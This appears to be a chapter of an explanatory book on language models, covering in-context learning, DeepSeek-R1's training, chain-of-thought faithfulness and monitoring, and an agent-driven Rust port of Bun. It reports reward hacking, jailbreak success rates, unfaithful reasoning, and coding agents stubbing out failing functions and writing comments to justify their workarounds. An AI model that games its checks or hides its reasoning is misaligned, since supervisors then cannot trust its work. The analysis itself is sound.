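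Later work found that larger models make more use of the answers in a prompt's examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) consistently reversed those answers, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models kept to the ordinary meanings, while large ones followed the reversed labels. Large models could also learn meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that reversed labels usually hurt the performance of the LLaMA and Falcon models significantly. These results do not contradict those of Min and colleagues, who used random answers, which contain no rule to follow. But they mean that a mistake in a prompt's examples might have no effect on one model and mislead a more capable one.

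### Longer contexts, images and sound

Current models can process far more text at once than GPT-3 could. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested several with contexts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, up to about 180 times GPT-3's limit. Reaching these lengths took much more computation, because full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

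Many models now accept images, and some accept sound. The system typically converts small patches of an image or short slices of a recording into lists of numbers like those for words, and the same attention calculation combines them with the text. This addresses a weakness that Brown and colleagues saw in GPT-3, which was trained only on text. However, a photograph or recording can now also carry an instruction to the model, and a check that covers only typed text would miss it.

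A model that can take in a long context may not use all of it well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, one of the better models, that rate rose from 3% to 12%.

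*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model's performance depends on where the relevant passage is in the context, and reports that failures often depend more on the complexity of the reasoning than on context length alone. The PredicateLongBench results are consistent with this. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the easier long tasks, but the performance of all of them dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. Newer models may do better.

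Models also differ in ways a user could not guess. *FronTalk* (2026) had models build web pages over a long conversation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the growing context fairly well, but Claude 4 Sonnet did well in early turns and much worse in later ones. Cutting its context to 10,000 tokens improved its results, so giving a model more information can make its work worse.

### The dispute over understanding

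People often say that language models have "contextual understanding". If this means that the context changes the output in appropriate ways, it can be tested and is often true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided on whether such behaviour amounts to understanding.

In one of the book's examples, a speaker's only praise for a colleague is that he is always on time, and many models correctly infer that the speaker does not think much of him. Sceptics reply that a model can make such inferences without its words being about anything. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol-grounding problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, and at some point a symbol has to connect to perception or to interaction with the world. The objection is stronger against GPT-3 than against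 a model trained on images and sound, although a sceptic could answer that recordings cannot replace acting in the world and seeing what happens.

Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer's definition, which requires causal knowledge of concepts, held as internal mental models. It also describes a framework in which the same machine can understand by one account and not by another, for instance if it behaves well but has no adequate internal model of the world. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) questions whether understanding needs a single owner. Its example is a jury whose members change every morning and rely on notes left by earlier panels. Such a jury might reach a sound verdict even though no juror ever grasped the whole case.

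The same paper objects to people who dismiss the question as pointless so long as the outputs are good. I think the objection is right for supervision, because we use what someone understands to predict what else they can do. If a person translates well between English and French, we assume without testing them that they can tell whether a word means the same thing in two English sentences. GPT-3 could translate well, but it did no better than chance at comparing word meanings. Even someone convinced that a model understands what it reads should not assume that it has the related abilities a person would have.

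### Testing when the user sets the task

Epic fixed the task, the inputs and the form of the output for its sepsis score, whereas GPT-3's users choose all three when they write a prompt. The developer therefore cannot have tested most of the tasks people will give GPT-3.

A test result supports conclusions only about cases like those tested. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 answered all 2,000 two-digit additions correctly, so we can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such sums, in that format, was below 0.15%. But it got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right. Anyone who knows arithmetic would see these as the same task, and a user who had watched GPT-3 add small numbers would have had no warning that it would usually fail on larger ones.

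Many tasks also have no agreed right answer. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to turn "poor" English into "good" English, and in one sentence about renting a house cheaply it fixed the grammar but dropped the word "cheap". That might be acceptable if only the grammar mattered, but not if the sentence had to keep its meaning. Readers also can't rely on clumsy writing to reveal errors. When about 80 people tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

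Keeping test questions out of the training data is also harder. OpenAI tried to remove its test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. In a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half the questions may have overlapped with the training text. Most scores changed little when the researchers excluded those questions, so the overlap probably had little effect in this case, but nobody could establish that without access to the training data.

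An institution can regain much of the sepsis score's testability by narrowing the task. A hospital could write one prompt for summarising discharge letters, fix the model version, and have doctors grade several hundred summaries before anyone relies on the model. It would have to repeat the test if the prompt or the model changed, or if the letters became much longer, because accuracy falls with length. Olsson and colleagues similarly note that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context.

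Narrowing the task does not help when the product is an open text box. The developer can test common requests and known dangers before release and check samples of real conversations afterwards. But some users will always be the first to try a particular task, and they may be the only people able to notice that the answer is wrong.

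## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning learned by trial and error

GPT-3 normally began its answer with the next token, even on five-digit sums, which it usually got wrong. Later models can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Users could already get ordinary language models to write such steps by putting worked solutions in the prompt or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write them without being asked because their developers trained them to.

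DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented early example of reasoning learned by trial and error. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model's weights in January 2025 with a long account of its training, and *Nature* published a version of the paper that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 had several more stages of training, mainly to make it readable and more useful outside mathematics and programming.

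### Why written steps add computation

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below before it can start. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential operations the model can do before it produces the next token, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains.

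Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a thousand swaps such as "exchange cups 2 and 4". The effect of each swap depends on where the ball is by then. A model that answers immediately has to work out the final position within its fixed number of layers. If it instead writes down the ball's position after every swap, each step requires only the last position it wrote and the next swap on the list. The text serves as its memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes.

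Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove how much this adds. For an input of n tokens and t(n) written steps, they show that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within roughly a given amount of time or memory. The symbol ⊆ means that the set on the right includes everything in the set on the left. The left half of the formula means that a transformer can imitate a computer by writing one token for each of the computer's steps, and the right half sets an upper limit on what the transformer can do.

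| Written steps | With n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, which probably excludes the cup game with any number of swaps |
| About log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cup game |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
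| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The limits in the table are marked "probably" because they depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reaches similar conclusions and adds that a transformer with no limit on its written steps can imitate any Turing machine.

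The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume an idealised form of attention and can require an impractical number of steps. At n² steps, a 10,000-token input would need around 100 million written tokens. In practice, models that answer immediately can fail on problems that require only a few consecutive operations. Still, the results explain how a model with fixed weights can solve harder problems just by writing more.

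### Questions with checkable answers

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach its model to reason. This method only needs a way to score the model's own attempts. Having people write solutions for the model to copy would have been expensive, and Guo and colleagues suspected that it would also confine the model to human ways of solving problems.

DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned next-token prediction on 14.8 trillion tokens. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program then checked the final answer against a reference answer for mathematics problems, and ran the code on test cases for programming problems. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for using the tags properly, but not for the content of its reasoning.

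DeepSeek's reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 17,000 from programming competitions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The company left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

DeepSeek also decided against using a neural network to grade answers to the reasoning tasks. A model can learn to exploit such a grader's flaws and produce answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this in another part of the project, where it used a neural network to reward helpfulness. The rewards kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

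### Scoring a group of answers

DeepSeek's training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case. The algorithm gives each answer i an advantage, which measures how its reward rᵢ compares with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. The right answer's advantage is therefore 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58.

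| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Correct answers therefore count the most when they are rare. If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, they all score the same and their advantages are zero, so the model learns only from questions it gets right only some of the time.

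The training program then changes the weights to increase this quantity:

J = average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. J rises when answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by too large a factor in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how much that distance counts. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the full training run.

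An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. Guo and colleagues also considered such predictions unreliable for long chains of thought, in which the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. GRPO avoids the second network by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. But it therefore rewards faulty steps as much as a sound derivation when two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right.

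During training, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. People chose the questions, the reference answers, the rewards, the maximum length and when to stop. R1's weights also do not change when it is used, so it does not learn autonomously in the strict sense, although Guo and colleagues call the process "self-evolution" and say that the model develops its strategies autonomously.

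### What R1-Zero gained, and the cost

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students, with numerical answers that a program can check. During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt at each problem. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts, the rate reached 86.7%.

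Because the contest is public, the model might have memorised answers. DeepSeek removed text that matched its test questions, but admits that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 contest is better evidence because it took place after training. The finished R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems (75%), compared with an average of 6.2 for human participants.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, although the reward did not favour length. This was partly the result of a decision by the developers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, and its use surged after about step 8,000.

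Reasoning at this length takes a lot of computation. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. When GPT-4o made 16 attempts at each problem and its most common answer was used, it wrote more tokens in total than R1 but hardly improved, probably because separate attempts cannot build on one another.

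The extra training, by contrast, cost only $294,000 in computing at rental prices, according to DeepSeek. That figure excludes the base model. A rule based only on training compute would barely distinguish R1 from V3-Base.

### What the later stages repaired

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions and at general writing. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

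First, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. Roughly three-quarters of these were reasoning problems, and the rest were tasks such as writing and translation. A final round of reinforcement learning included rewards for helpfulness and safety.

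| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % solved | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0), % of comparisons won | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
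| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024, % | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

The repairs worked, but R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on the science questions and the Chinese olympiad. When DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model, it slightly reduced programming performance. The final stage also needed neural networks to grade helpfulness and safety. Because of reward hacking, DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

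Including examples in the prompt greatly helped GPT-3 but consistently made R1 worse. DeepSeek therefore recommends that users simply describe the problem.

R1's safety training was also easy to get around. In DeepSeek's tests, 25.2% of its answers to risky questions were unsafe, and this rose to 85.9% when the questions included jailbreaks, wording designed to defeat a model's safety training. The unsafe rate for V3, the non-reasoning model built on the same base, rose from 17.6% to 36.4%. A separate filter reduced R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer. But the filter runs outside the model, so someone who downloads the weights has to supply their own.

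### Whether training adds ability or reliability

R1-Zero solved far more problems after training than before. It may have learned to solve new kinds of problems, or it may have become more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

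An invented example shows why k matters. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, while the trained model solves A on 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 6% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸ chance of solving it at least once. The base model is then almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves B.

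Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 problems it had rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them.

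DeepSeek's own paper offers some support. V3-Base's training data already contained a lot of written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Smaller models also gained more from copying R1 than from their own trial and error. A 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 47.0% for a similar one trained by reinforcement learning. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that copying a stronger model can add reasoning patterns, whereas the reinforcement learning they tested did not.

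*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite of what Yue and colleagues concluded, but for training with a curriculum, in which the developer controls the order of the problems. Both could be right, since Yue and colleagues examined the methods then available, on models much smaller than R1, and expected better exploration or longer training to achieve more.

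*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, allowing both the same number of tokens. The two were about level on an older set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. The researchers could not tell whether reasoning helps more with harder problems or the older answers had leaked into the training data. However, human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse, which suggests leakage.

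Reliability matters most to someone who needs one correct answer and cannot check it, and R1's training clearly improved reliability. The number of attempts matters more to an evaluator testing whether a model can do something dangerous at all, because a model that fails once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. A user who can check the results needs only one success.

### The Apple puzzles

The better-known part of Apple's study used four puzzles that the researchers could make harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. A program checked every move. The models included R1, its counterpart V3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. Each had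 25 attempts at each level of difficulty.

On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds failed completely. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

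*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the experiment had mistaken an inability to write out very long answers for an inability to reason. A tower of 15 disks, for example, takes 32,767 moves. At three tokens per move, the list would run to nearly 100,000 tokens, when the limit was 64,000. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a short program can solve a tower of any size.

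The reply weakens the claim of a fundamental limit, but neither objection explains why reasoning failed to help on the easy puzzles, where the solutions were short. Stopping halfway through a long procedure, whatever the reason, is also a problem for anyone who relies on a model to carry it out exactly. By the narrow test of whether writing out steps makes a model right more often, R1 reasons on competition mathematics and medium-difficulty puzzles, but not on the easiest puzzles.

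### Uneven ability

R1 improved on V3 most where a program could mark the answers quickly. Scores rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME 2024 and from 36.2% to 65.9% on recent programming problems. On real software repairs the gain was smaller, from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because testing a repair takes so long. Writing more steps cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and scores on short factual questions changed even less, rising from 24.9% to 30.1% in English and falling from 68.0% to 63.7% in Chinese.

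*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader et al., 2026) finds the same unevenness across the field. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on the graduate-level science test GPQA, and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, reasoning models had passed the experts. In 2025 a Google model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at an officially certified gold-medal level, within the time limit for human contestants. The models were much worse at judging their own answers. When researchers asked language models how confident they were, their stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100% whether or not the answers were right.

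The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure reasoning on problems where familiarity cannot help. People solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on 62% of 13,405 attempts, typically in a little over two minutes, and essentially every puzzle was solvable by at least some people. Leading models scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Newer models score far higher, so that result no longer shows what models cannot do. Comparing newer scores requires knowing which harness was used, meaning the software that presents the puzzles and manages the model's context, because a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

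The gaps can therefore close within a year or two, so a list of a model's weak points needs regular updating. As with GPT-3, success in one area is weak evidence of success in another.

### What supervisors can learn from the written steps

The Epic Sepsis Model gave doctors a number without an explanation, while R1 gives its users pages of text that look like an explanation. If that text accurately reflected how the model reached its answer, supervisors would have an account of its reasoning, which they never had with earlier systems.

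The training does not guarantee this, since R1-Zero's reward depended on the answer and the format. The style is also partly a product decision. R1-Zero mostly wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek then had human annotators rewrite some of its reasoning as natural conversation, and R1 learned to write "I" more often. Guo and colleagues warn that this may "elicit unwarranted trust from users", and say that the vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering.

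Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written steps mention it. In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the influenced answers. *Lie to Me* (2026), which cites that figure, reported 74.8% for R1. It used more explicit hints and counted looser wording as an acknowledgement, and the model may also have been updated in between. One measurement is evidently not enough to establish how faithful a model's reasoning is. Even by the higher figure, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the influenced answers.

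However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models, and suggested that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage this.

Another approach measures how much each written step affects the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the early and middle steps had most of the influence. On school mathematics problems, the model's answer was largely settled by step five of six. In one model, Gemma, later steps on a logic task interfered with a correct answer the model had already computed internally. A reader in a hurry would probably skip to the end of the reasoning, which may be the least useful part for learning where the answer came from.

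If the written steps mention a forbidden shortcut, the supervisor therefore has a good reason to investigate, but the model may still have used one that the steps leave out. Reading the steps also takes a long time. R1's average of 8,793 tokens per competition problem is very roughly 6,000 words, or 25 minutes of reading. An institution with thousands of cases a day would have to leave most of that reading to another program, and would then need to validate that program too.

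Merrill and Sabharwal's results give some reason to expect the written steps to remain useful. If a task needs more operations in a row than the model's layers allow, the model has to write something down. But people may not be able to understand what it writes, and R1-Zero's mixture of languages shows that rewarding only correct answers does not keep the text readable. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both the reasoning and the answer. That may remove harmful text from the steps, but it could also teach a model to leave out the signs a supervisor is looking for.

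OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) says its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a separate concern about Astra's design, a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times. This lets the model do more of its computation before it writes anything down. The safety experts Fortune cites worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

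## Rewriting Bun in Rust: agents that choose and use tools

DeepSeek-R1 could check its work only by writing more text. An agent can also run a program and use the result to decide what to do next. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to port, or translate, Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that one engineer finished the port in 11 days using about 50 agent workflows.

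Almost everything known about how the port went comes from Sumner, who has a stake in the result. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Bun is open source, so outsiders can inspect the code the agents produced, but repeating the experiment is harder. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

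### The agent loop

An agent starts with a goal and a description of each tool it may use. The software around the model then runs a loop:

```
context = goal + descriptions of the tools
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a final answer: stop
    result = run the tool call in output
    context = context + output + result
```

A tool call is ordinary model output in an agreed format, such as `{"tool": "run_test", "file": "blob.test.ts"}`. The surrounding software detects the format, checks that the operator allows that tool, runs it and adds the result to the model's context. None of this changes the model's weights.

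The following trace is invented, but the bug is one that Sumner describes. The goal is to make a failing test pass.

| Step | Model's output | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | The program crashes on a text file with an odd number of bytes |
| 2 | Plan: find out what the old code did with the last byte. Open the Zig file | The old code ignored the leftover byte |
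| 3 | Revised plan: ignore it in Rust too. Edit one line | File saved |
| 4 | Run the test again | The test passes |
| 5 | Final answer: fixed | – |

The model could not have planned step 3 at the start because that step depended on what the Zig file contained. The results also come from outside the model. R1 could write "wait" and then repeat its mistake, but a program that crashes keeps crashing until someone fixes it.

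Researchers developed the parts of this loop over about two years. ReAct, from Princeton and Google in 2022, prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up on Wikipedia. Toolformer, from Meta in 2023, trained a model to call tools such as a calculator. The researchers had the model insert trial calls into ordinary text and kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface. This lets a developer describe a function to the model, which can then return the function's name and inputs in a structured form. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools, so a toolmaker does not have to write a separate connection for every AI product.

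Earlier automation mostly used a fixed pipeline. A script might compile new code, run the tests and email the failures, always in that order, and its author could list every path through it. An agent that picks one of five tools at each of 20 steps has 5²⁰ possible sequences, about 95 trillion, before counting the different inputs each tool accepts. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents need supervision while they run, because nobody can list all their possible actions and failures beforehand.

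A supervisor who can't list every possible sequence of tool calls can still limit which tools an agent has. An agent that can only read files can't delete them, whatever order it reads them in. But coding agents usually have a tool that can run any command on a computer, which removes most of this protection.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner wanted to leave Zig because of recurring memory bugs. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, exactly once and at the right time. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects much of the code that would release it incorrectly.

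He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express patterns from the Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. A workflow then went through every data structure to determine how long its memory had to last. He tried the process on three Zig files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner compares this to code review among people, where authors want their work accepted and so judge it poorly. In one case, the new code handed memory to another library and then released it too early. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent caught the mistake.

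At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first. Sumner then used the compiler and the tests to produce lists of faults, which the workflows divided among the agents.

| Stage | Faults to work through |
|---|---|
| Compile the code | About 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by component |
| Run Bun's basic commands | A crash report for each command that failed |
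| Run the tests on one machine | Failures from about 100 test files at a time |
| Run the tests on six platforms | 972 failing test files, down to 23 after two days |

The tests passed on all six platforms on 14 May, and Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code. He estimates that the computing cost about $165,000 and that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work.

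The port followed a fixed order of writing, reviewing and correcting, but the agents chose which files to read and, within limits, which commands to run. Sumner spent most of the 11 days checking their output for problems. When he found one, he changed the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, so that the same mistake would not recur in hundreds of other files.

### What went wrong

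About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. They shared a copy of the code and used git, a program that records changes to files. One agent ran a command that sets unfinished work aside, another ran the command that brings it back, and then an agent ran one that discards uncommitted changes. Each command is routine for a programmer working alone. Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid these commands and split the agents among four separate copies of the code.

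Later, Sumner asked the agents to make all the components compile, and they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing. This resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw in training. The agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

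Agents running many tests at once could also overload the machine, because some tests start around 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk. Sumner writes that preventing this took more than asking the agents, so he had the operating system cap their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The ban on git commands was an instruction that the model might not always follow, while the memory cap worked whatever the model wrote. A supervisor would presumably want a control like the memory cap for anything that can't be undone. In Sumner's case, the worst likely outcome was some lost work, because no customer was using the new code yet.

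### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually make at least one mistake in 100 steps. The Bun port took 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), not counting merges. If each commit had a 99.9% chance of being correct and nobody had corrected anything, the chance of a port with no mistakes would have been about 1 in 670.

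Agents do correct things, though, and this changes the calculation. Suppose each attempt at a step is wrong with probability e, a check catches a share c of the wrong attempts, and the agent tries again whenever the check fails. If the check never rejects correct work, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

With e = 1% and c = 90%, about 0.1% of accepted steps are wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. A check that catches half the errors raises that chance only to 60%. A good check therefore helps about as much as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth, and is probably easier to get.

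This depends on the check catching mistakes that the agent tends to make. If two reviewers each miss half the bugs independently, together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same half, the second reviewer adds nothing. Sumner's reviewing agents had separate contexts, so they didn't see the writing agents' justifications, but they ran on the same model and probably shared some blind spots. The compiler and the tests were more independent because they don't use a language model.

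Errors also aren't independent in practice, because a misunderstanding about how Rust works can appear in every file where it matters. The simple formula therefore underestimates both the chance of finishing without any error and the number of errors when something does go wrong. A repeated error is easier to fix everywhere once someone has noticed it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

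p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, p is the model's probability of success, and s sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a made-up s of 1, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work unattended. A model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. Most supervisors would want a success rate far above 50%, and Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's horizons at 80% success are much shorter.

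Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time-horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks could then measure. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skips some releases because METR has limited capacity, so we can't infer anything about a model from its absence.

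The recent numbers are very uncertain. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Changing the tasks also changes the results. When METR introduced a larger set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

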